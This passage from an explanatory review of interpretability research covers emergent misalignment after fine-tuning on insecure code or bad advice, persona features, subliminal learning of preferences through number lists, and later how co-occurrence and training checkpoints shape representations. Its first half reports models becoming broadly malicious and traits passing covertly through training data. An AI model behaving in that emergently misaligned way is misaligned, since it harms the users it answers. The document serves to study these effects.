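The researchers looked for relevant features using SAEs that others had published. They kept the 100 latents whose activity correlated most strongly with code being insecure rather than secure. They found 100 latents for secure code in the same way, and 100 for toxic language using texts with very high or very low toxicity ratings. The toxic latents raised the scores of swear words, and the insecure-code latents raised the scores of tokens related to file access. To compare two sets of latents, the researchers averaged the highest cosine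 similarities between them.

In Gemma-2 2B, the average was 0.209 between insecure-code and toxic latents, and 0.047 between secure-code and toxic latents. The lower figure is about what chance would produce, because the highest of 100 cosines between random directions in 2,304 dimensions averages about 0.05. The higher figure is well above chance, but a latent on both lists would have a cosine of 1 with itself, so about 17 shared latents would account for the whole difference. The difference between the two kinds of code appeared in nearly every layer, and similarity to the toxic latents was highest in the early layers.

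The researchers also tested Gemma-2 2B at intervals over about 300 training steps, measuring how well its hidden states on the test questions matched each group of features. The match with insecure-code features rose quickly, even though the questions were not about code. The match with toxic features rose too, while the match with secure-code features stayed flat or fell. The number of misaligned answers increased over the same period. The explanation predicts this pattern, but anything that made the model more malicious would probably strengthen its toxic features as well.

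Finally, they used similarity to filter the training data. From a mixture of secure and insecure examples, they removed the half whose features lay closest to the toxic ones:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Whole mixture | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
| Filtered by a language model's judgement | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half closest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

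The filter reduced the number of misaligned answers by 34.5%. As measured by perplexity, the filtered model predicted insecure code about as well as the model trained on a random half of the data, so the filter must have kept a good deal of insecure code and removed the examples that did the most harm. A language model that judged the text without looking at any internal features did almost as well as the filter. The experiment shows that similarity helps identify harmful examples, but it does not show that overlapping directions cause the harm.

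### Does closeness predict misaligned answers?

If the explanation is right, models whose insecure-code features lie closer to toxic ones should give more misaligned answers after training on insecure code. The results for the five models are mixed:

| Model | Similarity to toxic features, secure code | Misaligned answers, secure code | Similarity to toxic features, insecure code | Misaligned answers, insecure code |
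|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 56 | 0.209 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 16 | 0.173 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0 | 0.139 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 11 | 0.303 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 11 | 0.168 | 81 |

Among the three Gemma models, the larger ones have lower similarity and gave fewer misaligned answers after training on insecure code. But Llama has by far the highest similarity and gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss. Across all five models, the correlation between the last two columns is only about 0.03. Comparing cosines between models is risky because each model has its own SAE and number of dimensions. This weakens both the case against the explanation and the support from the Gemma models. Moreover, after training on bad advice, Gemma-2 9B gave more misaligned answers than the 2B model in every domain tested.

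A comparison within one model is safer. In Gemma-2 2B, insecure code had a similarity to toxic features of 0.209 and led to 97 misaligned answers. The figures were 0.254 and 297 for bad health advice, 0.270 and 419 for bad career advice, and 0.280 and 347 for bad legal advice, so the order is nearly the same on both measures. However, training on secure code also led to 56 misaligned answers, although its features were no closer to toxic ones than random directions would be, so something other than overlap must have caused many of these.

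Feature overlap also has trouble explaining the results with the educational version of insecure code. Training on this version should strengthen a feature for insecure code about as much as training on the original does. The overlap with toxic features should then cause similar harm, but in GPT-4o it did not. The explanation could still hold if the model represents the two versions with different features, but then the code's subject matter would not be the cause of the malice.

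Nadaf measured how training on one subject spreads to another directly in the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, by comparing the first training step on each kind of text with the weight change that would most favour misaligned answers over good ones. The cosine similarity was higher for harmless chat (0.0233) than for insecure code (0.0192). For the same code, the insecure version pushed the model towards misaligned answers only about 7% harder than the educational version. The first step on almost any text therefore pushes the model somewhat towards misaligned answers, although training on harmless chat does not normally make a model malicious.

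Even if overlap causes part of the problem, the features may be close for reasons other than lack of room. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that people who discuss insecure code online often use angry or abusive language. Insecure code and abuse are also both harmful, so their features may be close because their meanings are related. In the terms used earlier for toy networks, that would be association rather than packing. An accidental overlap should vary from model to model, but in all five models, from three developers, insecure code is closer to toxic language than secure code is. The researchers describe their evidence as mainly correlational, and they have not moved the features apart to check whether misalignment decreases.

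### Personas

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, which does not require code and malice to be close to each other. During pretraining, a model learns to write in the voices of many kinds of people, including malicious ones. A malicious voice makes bad advice more probable, so training on bad advice strengthens that voice, and this changes the model's answers on other subjects too. Similarly, a model trained on a sentence that links joy and vermilion might learn to write like an eccentric poet, and so also call polluted water vermilion, even if the two concepts had not moved closer together.

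This account can explain the result of the educational control. A teacher preparing a security course could write the same flawed code without malice, so training on code requested for a course should not strengthen a malicious voice as much.

To find features for such voices, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared the latents' average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then took the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most, steered the original model with each by adding its direction to the hidden states, and selected those with the strongest effect. The most effective latent, which the researchers call the toxic persona, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment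 in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other effective latents respond to sarcasm, such as deliberately terrible advice.

The toxic persona latent became clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but the model's answers did not become misaligned until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Measuring the latent therefore revealed an effect of training that testing the answers did not show.

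Other models have similar features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that training four open models on harmful data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering an ordinary model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. A search of a million web documents for the origins of these features repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

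Nadaf tested whether such a persona has to be available for misalignment to develop. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference between the hidden states reflected the change in speaker. Nadaf used these differences to extract four directions in each of four domains, including code and sport. The sets of directions from different domains had an overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

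Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the hidden states throughout training, the rate fell to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation because the directions came from a model that had not yet been fine-tuned on the bad advice.

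But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. The directions may represent bad characters in general, in which case the model can't imitate one in any domain without them. Removing them after training instead eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, which suggests that other directions also contributed by then. The experiment covered only one model.

The persona account and the overlap account could both be partly right. If a malicious persona appears both in texts that contain insecure code and in toxic texts, latents associated with that persona would bring the two groups of features closer together. Their similarity would then reflect the shared persona, and strengthening that persona would cause the harmful behaviour.

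### Why a general lesson can be easier to learn

Neither account explains why the model trained on old bird names did not simply learn to be old-fashioned about birds. Betley, Cocola and colleagues approach the question with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) × P(H)

The first factor on the right is how probable the hypothesis makes the data, and the second is how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. Suppose a modern assistant would give an archaic bird name 1% of the time and a nineteenth-century speaker would give one 50% of the time. Ten archaic names in a row are then about 10¹⁷ (50¹⁰) times as probable from the nineteenth-century speaker. But a speaker who is old-fashioned only about birds fits the data just as well, so the choice between that speaker and the nineteenth-century one depends on P(H).

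The pretraining texts contain many nineteenth-century speakers and presumably none who become old-fashioned only when someone asks about birds. Using the old style only for birds is also more complicated, because the model has to recognise the subject as well as change its style. Every training example is about birds, so training never penalises the model for using the old style elsewhere. The researchers call this explanation speculative and after the fact, and they have no general theory that predicts how training on a given set of texts will change a model.

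Experiments on emergent misalignment fit this explanation. Turner and colleagues (2025) compared models that gave bad advice only about medicine with models that had become generally misaligned. To fit the training texts equally well, the narrow models needed larger changes to their weights. Soligo, Turner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues summarise the result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) as showing that the general solution is easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability.

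Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer training towards a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, using different schedules for the size of the training steps. No schedule produced a model that had learned the financial advice equally well but behaved clearly better on other subjects. An easily reached narrow solution may still exist, since they tried only two families of schedules on one dataset.

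Their other experiments suggest that closeness matters, though between whole questions instead of between concepts. Fine-tuning shifted the hidden states of training questions and unrelated test questions in similar directions. At the last token, the shifts were more alike for test questions whose hidden states had overlapped more with those of the training questions before fine-tuning. The hidden states from before fine-tuning also predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the later answers were. The effect on an unrelated question therefore depends partly on how the model already represents it.

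As of November 2026, researchers have not settled why narrow training generalises so broadly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause contested and notes that the existing explanations cannot yet be tested against one another.

### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Training can change a model's behaviour even when the training texts seem to have no relevant content. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then preferred owls. They called this effect subliminal learning. It works mainly when the teacher and the student start out as the same model.

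Minegishi and colleagues suggest their overlap account might also apply here, with certain numbers represented close to owls. Zur, Ying and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a specific version, called token entanglement, in which the overlap is in the unembeddings. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives "owl" and "087" as an example of an entangled pair.

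A language model has far more tokens than hidden dimensions, so their unembeddings cannot all be perpendicular. Suppose the unembeddings of "owl" and "087" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2. Adding ten times the "owl" unembedding to the last hidden state raises the score of "owl" by 10 and that of "087" by 2. That makes "087" about seven times as probable relative to a number whose unembedding is perpendicular to that of "owl". A teacher model that favours owls would therefore write "087" more often. Training the student model to write "087" would push its hidden states towards the unembedding of "087", which would also raise the score of "owl".

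This would be an unexpected association caused purely by packing, since nothing in ordinary text connects owls with 087. However, the effect does not require entangled tokens. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which the preference still passed to the student when the training data contained no entangled tokens. The transfer depended on the numbers where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. Blank and colleagues add that a higher score for "cat" cannot explain why a student that has learned to love cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. If training had only raised the token's score, the student should name the cat as both its favourite and its least favourite animal.

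### How much the unembeddings explain

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, used prompts rather than training to measure how well unembeddings predict the link between numbers and animals in two Llama 3.1 models. Each prompt told the model that it loved a certain number and then asked for its favourite animal. For 18 animals and 1,110 numbers, Velmurugan compared the probability of the animal with the cosine between the animal's and the number's unembeddings. The average correlation was 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

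Velmurugan then replaced the hidden state at the answer position, halfway through the network, with the one from a prompt about a different number. On a scale where 1 means that the answer entirely follows the inserted state, the smaller model scored 0.04 and the larger one 0.77. The hidden state that determines the answer thus forms relatively early in the larger model, where the unembeddings predict the answer less well. Both models have fixed unembeddings, so any differences between prompts must come from the layers before them.

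These results concern prompts, and the unembeddings might matter more during training, so Velmurugan compared the measurements with published results on how strongly students had acquired preferences for 16 animals. Unembedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.56 with these results, which was suggestive but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The effect of steering the original model towards each animal had a correlation of 0.77.

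*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) provides evidence that unembeddings can carry a preference. In one experiment, the researchers trained a student to prefer a certain number, then replaced that number's unembedding and left the rest of the student unchanged. When the replacement did not overlap with the number's former neighbours, the preference disappeared from the output. Across 27 replacements, those with more overlap produced a larger rise in the number's score, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This experiment manipulates closeness directly, which the work on insecure code does not. However, 36 of the number's 40 nearest neighbours were other numbers, so the result does not show that a number and an owl are close enough to produce the same effect.

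### A direction instead of a pair of tokens

Blank and colleagues found that most of the effect passes through a single direction in the hidden states. They averaged the difference between a model's hidden states when it was instructed to love an animal and when it was given a neutral instruction, and called the result the teacher vector. They then measured how fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's hidden states. The cosine between this shift and the teacher vector rose steadily during training, but stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers.

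Removing the teacher vector while the teacher was writing its numbers left students with almost no preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference. The method also predicted which preferences would pass to a student. Steering the original model with the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change its favourite animal, and students did not learn to prefer these animals either.

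Numbers can carry a preference without resembling it because a vector for loving owls also slightly changes the probabilities of numbers, since the same later layers process everything. A student that starts as the same model as its teacher can reproduce those changes by learning the same vector, which then also affects its answers about animals. In a different model, the vector for loving owls would change the probabilities of numbers differently, which fits the finding that preferences rarely pass between different models. Students also learned random vectors from their teachers' numbers, although these vectors had no recognisable effect on the subjects the models wrote about.

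As with personas, a shared internal cause connects the numbers and the animal. Their vectors do not have to be close before training or move closer during it.

### Dependence on the fine-tuning method

Most experiments on open models use a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on top:

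W = W₀ + s BA

Here s is a fixed scale. The rank, the number of columns in B, limits how many separate patterns the change can contain. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was weak at very low and very high ranks. A preference for cats passed best to students of the model Qwen2.5-7B at rank 8, and preferences for owls, eagles and wolves at rank 64. A preference for dolphins did not pass at any rank. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

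Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning in three models when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, subliminal learning occurred when they used Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, but not when they used plain gradient descent, although both methods could fit the numbers about equally well. With plain gradient descent, a few parameters with very large gradients drowned out the weak but consistent signal from the teacher vector. Another group obtained the effect with plain gradient descent after adjusting the training settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this.

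Whether the same numbers create a preference for owls therefore depends on how a developer trains the model. This counts against any explanation that relies only on the texts and the original unembeddings, because both are the same in every case. The implications for OpenAI's models are less clear. Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent subliminal learning in those models, but they fine-tuned them through a service that does not disclose its training method.

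The effect also depends on the words around the numbers. Qwen's training prompts began with a standard sentence saying that the model was Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student trained with this sentence mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when the test prompt also began with it. When the sentence was left out of the test prompt, the figure fell to 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. Applying the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, while applying them everywhere except at that word largely removed it.

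So the student had learned to associate the animal with an opening sentence that appeared with every list of numbers. A researcher who compared only the vectors for animals and numbers would have missed this link.

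## Evidence from training corpora and saved checkpoints

Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, so hardly anyone can afford to repeat it with a few sentences left out to test their effect. But some developers publish the training corpus along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can then count how often two words had occurred together by a given checkpoint and compare that count with the model's vectors for those words at that checkpoint.

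This evidence comes from full-scale pretraining, but it is correlational because researchers don't intervene in the training. For example, "France" and "Paris" often occur together, but they are also both common words, share many contexts and have related meanings. Any of these facts could explain how a model represents them.

### Counting co-occurrences in training batches

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines why models represent some factual relations in a simple, linear way but not others. The study covers 24 relations, such as a country's largest city or a person's mother, which involve about 10,000 names.

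Merullo and colleagues mainly studied two versions of OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. OLMo's developers publish enough detail for others to rebuild its training batches in their original order. Each batch contains sequences of fixed length, so a long document is often split across several sequences. The researchers counted two names as co-occurring if they appeared in the same sequence. Searching about 2 trillion tokens took roughly a day on 900 processors. Counts over whole documents were slightly higher because they included pairs of names that never appeared in the same sequence. The original batches for a third model, GPT-J, were not available, so the researchers had to use whole-document counts.

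### Scoring a linear relation

Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model might predict "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state of "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and o the last hidden state, from which the model predicts the next token. Many nonlinear steps lie between the two, but for some relations one linear formula approximates them all:

o ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician. The researchers estimated them from eight examples per relation by calculating how small changes in s affect o.

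They scored the formula on faithfulness, which is how often it leads to the same next token as the model, and causality, which is how often it can be used to change the model's answer. For example, they used W to calculate an edit to the hidden state of "Miles Davis" that should make the model answer "guitar", then checked whether it did. They relied mainly on causality because the formula can easily imitate an early checkpoint that gives almost everyone the same instrument.

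Causality correlated more strongly with how often a relation's subjects and objects occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs had occurred together, on average, more than about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to tell. Some relations below these thresholds also had good linear formulas.

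The number of co-occurrences seems to matter more than the stage of training. Relations with enough co-occurrences were already likely to have a good formula after 41 billion tokens, the earliest of the eight checkpoints. This makes it less likely that the correlation arises only because co-occurrence counts and model quality both rise during training.

Causality and accuracy usually matched, but not for stars and their constellations. These pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five solved examples, but causality was only 44%. A model can thus connect two names in its output without using one linear formula for the whole relation. For eight common-sense relations, such as a fruit and the colour of its outside, the correlation between causality and co-occurrence was much weaker, at 0.42. Merullo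 and colleagues suspect that co-occurrence poorly measures how often a text expresses such relations.

### Estimating word counts from the model

If co-occurrence and linear structure are so closely related, the structure should help to estimate the counts. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression model on OLMo-7B and then used it to estimate how often names occurred in GPT-J's training corpus. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the real number:

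| Basis of the estimate | Objects alone | Subject–object pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average frequency only | 31% | 57% |
| The model's probabilities and accuracy | 42% | 66% |
| The same, plus scores for the linear formula | 65% | 76% |

The scores helped most in estimating how often single names occur. The researchers consider the estimates for pairs barely better than the baseline. In the opposite direction, from GPT-J to OLMo, estimates from the full set of scores were right for 68% of pairs, and estimates from the average alone were right for 67%. Individual estimates can also be far off. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times, but the regression estimated 5,826 when it used Prince William as the subject and 131 when it used Prince Harry.

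### A consistent mapping is not a short distance

A linear formula can predict capitals accurately even if the vectors for France and Paris are not close. Suppose W rotates every vector by 90 degrees and b is zero. If France is (1, 0) and Peru is (0, 1), the formula gives (0, 1) for Paris and (-1, 0) for Lima. Even if both predictions are exactly right, each country is perpendicular to its capital, and Paris has the same vector as Peru. In the real models, s and o also come from different layers, so their cosine would be hard to interpret.

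The causality score relates more closely to raised probability, since it tests whether changing one concept changes the model's next output. It also describes a whole relation rather than a single pair. A thousand sentences connecting joy with vermilion would not define a relation between feelings and colours, which would need many feelings, each with its own colour. The thresholds therefore do not show how many co-occurrences are needed to link two concepts.

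Merullo and colleagues say they cannot draw causal conclusions without pretraining a model again with the co-occurrences of some pairs removed. They also used raw co-occurrence counts, whereas in the theory of word vectors, closeness is related to how much more often than chance two words occur together.

### Co-occurrence matters most early in training

Other studies suggest that the influence of co-occurrence depends on the stage of training. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models on speech addressed to children, with separate tokens for things in the surroundings and for the words people say. At each checkpoint, they tested how well co-occurrence counts explained how much a thing's token helped the model predict the matching word. In transformers, learning followed the counts at first, but later improvements depended on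 something else. In an LSTM, an older type of network, the counts explained more and more of the results, but the network hardly got better at using the surroundings to predict words.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also links co-occurrence to early training. Averages over the whole corpus, which correlate strongly with co-occurrence, predicted the course models followed early in training. They also predicted much of how the average hidden state for a word changes from layer to layer. Specific links may take longer to form. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained models on invented biographies. The models first learned how common each answer was, and learned which person it belonged to only after a plateau.

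### Features that appear and merge

Researchers can also follow individual features from one checkpoint to the next. Separate sparse autoencoders for each checkpoint would make this difficult, because nothing matches the latents of one to those of another. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore used crosscoders, which learn a single list of latents z for several checkpoints:

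z = ReLU(Σ U(c) h(c) + b)

ĥ(c) = D(c) z + b(c)

Here h(c) is the hidden state at checkpoint c, taken for the same token in the same text at every checkpoint, and the sum runs over the checkpoints. Each checkpoint has its own matrix D(c) of feature directions. If the whole space rotates between two checkpoints, a feature's direction can rotate with it, and the crosscoder can still represent it as the same feature at both.

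Bayazit and colleagues applied this method to the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. They looked for latents that help a model choose between a singular and a plural verb. For each latent, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the model's preference for the right verb, and then compared this effect across checkpoints.

Pythia's accuracy on such choices rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Early on, it relied on latents for particular tokens, such as the "ans" in "vans". By 4 billion tokens, one important latent responded to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". More latents became important long after accuracy had levelled off. For example, a latent for prepositions had almost no effect at 1 or 4 billion tokens but a clear effect at 286 billion.

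As BLOOM trained on text in many languages, some of its features merged. After 6 billion tokens, it often had separate latents for separate languages, such as one for the main verb in English sentences. Later, more of the important latents were shared by several languages. Among the ten latents most important to the singular–plural task in each language, the overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens but was much higher at 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer latents with the other languages, and most of those that Hindi shared responded to punctuation or brackets.

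If two words come to activate the same latent, their hidden states gain a common component, which can bring them closer together. Words from different languages seldom appear in the same sentence, so when they come to share a latent, similar use is probably a better explanation than direct co-occurrence. However, other components could still move the words apart, and Bayazit and colleagues measured the importance of latents, not the angle between words. They also note that naming latents is partly subjective and that their gradient-based estimates do not strictly establish causes.

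### A space that expands and contracts

The whole space changes during pretraining, which affects the distance between almost any two words. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many dimensions a model effectively uses. They ran 15,000 text sequences through checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models and took the last hidden state of each sequence. If p(i) is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction, the effective rank is

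exp(−Σ p(i) ln p(i))

The effective rank is 4 when four directions each hold a quarter of the variance, but only 1.4 when two directions hold 90% and 10%, because the second direction adds so little.

The effective rank went through three phases, although the models' loss fell almost steadily throughout:

- During a short warm-up, the hidden states collapsed onto a few dominant directions.
- The space then expanded, and the effective rank grew two- to threefold. The models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the corpus, and this match peaked towards the end of the phase.
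- Finally, the space contracted unevenly, keeping its variance along the strongest directions and losing it along others. Most of the improvement on a test of factual questions came in this phase.

OLMo-2 7B's representation space showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training. Fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers expanded it again.

These phases change cosines even between unrelated words. In a space with 100 equally used dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.10. With 300 dimensions, this falls to about ±0.06. Two words can therefore seem to become less related just because the space uses more dimensions.

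Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, used a simpler measure. Dispersion is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between all pairs of hidden states in a sample. To test whether training separates only unrelated texts, they collected 500 groups of 100 Wikipedia passages. The passages in each group dealt with the same subject and were followed by the same ten words. As a model with the LLaMA-3.2-1B architecture trained, distances grew both between groups and between the very similar passages within each group.

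Dispersion can keep growing while the effective rank falls, because only dispersion depends on the mean of the hidden states. A large mean raises the cosine similarity between hidden states and so lowers dispersion. If the mean shrinks during training, dispersion grows even if the arrangement of the hidden states around the mean stays the same.

When Li, Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-1B on Wikipedia text, the hidden states for that text also became more dispersed, and training all the weights had a larger effect than LoRA. Fine-tuning on sentences about joy and vermilion might likewise lower the cosine similarity between the two concepts while bringing them closer relative to other pairs.

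### What a rising probe score means

Many checkpoint studies train a probe at each checkpoint instead of measuring distances, and treat a rise in the probe's score as a sign that the model is learning the concept. But the score can be high before the model has learned anything. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that a probe trained to identify which of two people a sentence refers to was already 92.8% accurate on Pythia-6.9B when the model's weights were still random.

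Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, argued that a rise in a probe's score or a model's performance on a concept does not by itself show that training is currently acting on that concept. The score could also rise because hidden states become more informative in general. They trained a probe to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb should be singular or plural. It was 93% accurate, but a baseline that used only the last word before the verb reached 84.7%. A model that only got better at identifying words could therefore raise the probe's score considerably.

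Their alternative, Concept Energy, measures whether the loss is especially sensitive to changes along the directions a probe uses. They calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each hidden state, which shows how a small change in the hidden state would affect the next-word prediction. They then find the share π of the squared gradients that lies within the probe's k directions, out of d dimensions in total:

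engagement = log₂ [π / (k/d)]

Concept Energy is the engagement for the real task minus the engagement for a control task with random labels. For example, the probe for parts of speech uses 15 of the 1,024 dimensions in Pythia-410M, so 15 random directions would contain about 1.5% of the squared gradients. If the real probe's directions contain 5.9% and the control probe's contain 2.9%, their engagements are 2 and 1, so the Concept Energy is 1.

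Wang, Mallinar and colleagues measured this for 12 concepts, including parts of speech and types of name, at 19 checkpoints. The first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity for 11 concepts in Pythia-410M and for nine in Pythia-1B. But half of the total energy had accumulated before that rise for only four concepts in each model, so the order depends on how one dates the energy. In almost half of the cases, Concept Energy peaked more than once, sometimes long after the probe's score had levelled off.

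Pythia-410M's predictions were closest to overall word frequencies in Wikipedia after 256 training steps and then moved away from them, but a probe could still read a word's frequency from the hidden states long afterwards. The researchers caution that Concept Energy shows only that the loss is sensitive to the directions a probe has found, so it too does not establish that a model uses a concept. It also does not measure the distance between two concepts.

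### Separating one pair from the rest of the space

Some measurements of change during training cannot show whether two words have moved closer together. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared each word's vector at a checkpoint with the same word's vector at the end of training. In Pythia, the similarity began to rise well after a billion tokens and levelled off only after 100 billion, so the vectors kept moving for much of training. But if all the vectors rotated together, each could move a long way without getting closer to any other.

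Control pairs measured at the same checkpoint help here, as they do in fine-tuning experiments. Suppose they match joy and vermilion in frequency and in type, one feeling and one colour each. With invented cosines, the result might be:

| Tokens seen | Joy and vermilion | Average of control pairs | Standard deviation of control pairs | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
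| 10 billion | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 100 billion | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

The raw cosine of joy and vermilion would mislead a reader about when the pair becomes unusually close. Between 1 and 10 billion tokens, the cosine falls, but the control pairs move apart much further, so the pair becomes unusually close. The pair no longer stands out from the controls by 100 billion tokens, even though its cosine has risen since 10 billion.

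The choice of prompts adds noise to any such comparison. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, proposes a way to measure this noise in a study of how a code model's neurons respond to parts of the programming language Python. Wilam generates two sets of prompts with the same core code but different surroundings and calculates a profile of the neurons' responses from each. The distance between two profiles is

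d = √(2(1 − cosine))

If the two sets of prompts give profiles with a cosine similarity of 0.98, the noise is a distance of 0.2. Two checkpoints whose profiles have a cosine similarity of 0.92 are 0.4 apart, or twice the noise. If neighbouring checkpoints differ by less than the noise, the method cannot show that a change happened between them.

To connect such a measurement to particular texts, a researcher could use OLMo's published batches to count the training sequences containing both "joy" and "vermilion" between any two checkpoints. If the two words moved closer together than the control pairs did, mainly in intervals with many such sequences, co-occurrence would be a more plausible cause than general changes in the space. The same sequences might still contain other words that connect the two, and only training without those words could rule that out.

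## What sparse autoencoders show about which concepts are neighbours

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. A researcher can start from one concept and list whatever lies nearest to it, which can turn up surprising neighbours without anyone having to guess the pair first. But the list depends on the dictionary as well as the model, so different dictionaries for the same model can give different neighbours.

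### The neighbourhood of the Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known map of this kind comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), which trained three SAEs on hidden states from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, each with its own direction. In the largest, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

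One latent in the largest dictionary responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text in many languages and in pictures. Templeton and colleagues found its neighbours by calculating the cosine similarity between its direction and those of other latents. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, were close by. Those for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County were further away, and those for tourist attractions on another continent, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were further still. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic also lists the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, a Hitchcock film set in San Francisco, as neighbours.

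These neighbours are related to the bridge in different ways. Alcatraz is in the same city and *Vertigo* is set there, and both probably appear in many of the same texts as the bridge. The Isle of Skye has no connection with the bridge, but people write about both as places to visit. The map mixes things that occur together, like coffee and cup, with things of the same kind, like coffee and tea. It also links concepts that share a word. Latents for immunity in legal and social contexts appeared in the neighbourhood of a latent for immunology, though well apart from the other latents there.

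Templeton and colleagues chose these neighbourhoods as examples and did not measure how often a neighbour is unrelated. They also found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs in their largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. Whether a concept had a latent depended mainly on how often it occurred in text. They estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active latents. A rare colour such as vermilion might therefore have no latent, and then it could not appear among joy's neighbours even if the model linked the two.

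### Two directions for each latent

Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines the hidden states that activate it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstructed hidden state. The map of Claude uses the cosine between decoder directions. Latents with similar decoder directions represent similar changes to the hidden state, while latents with similar encoder directions are activated by similar hidden states. A pair can be close by one measure and not by the other.

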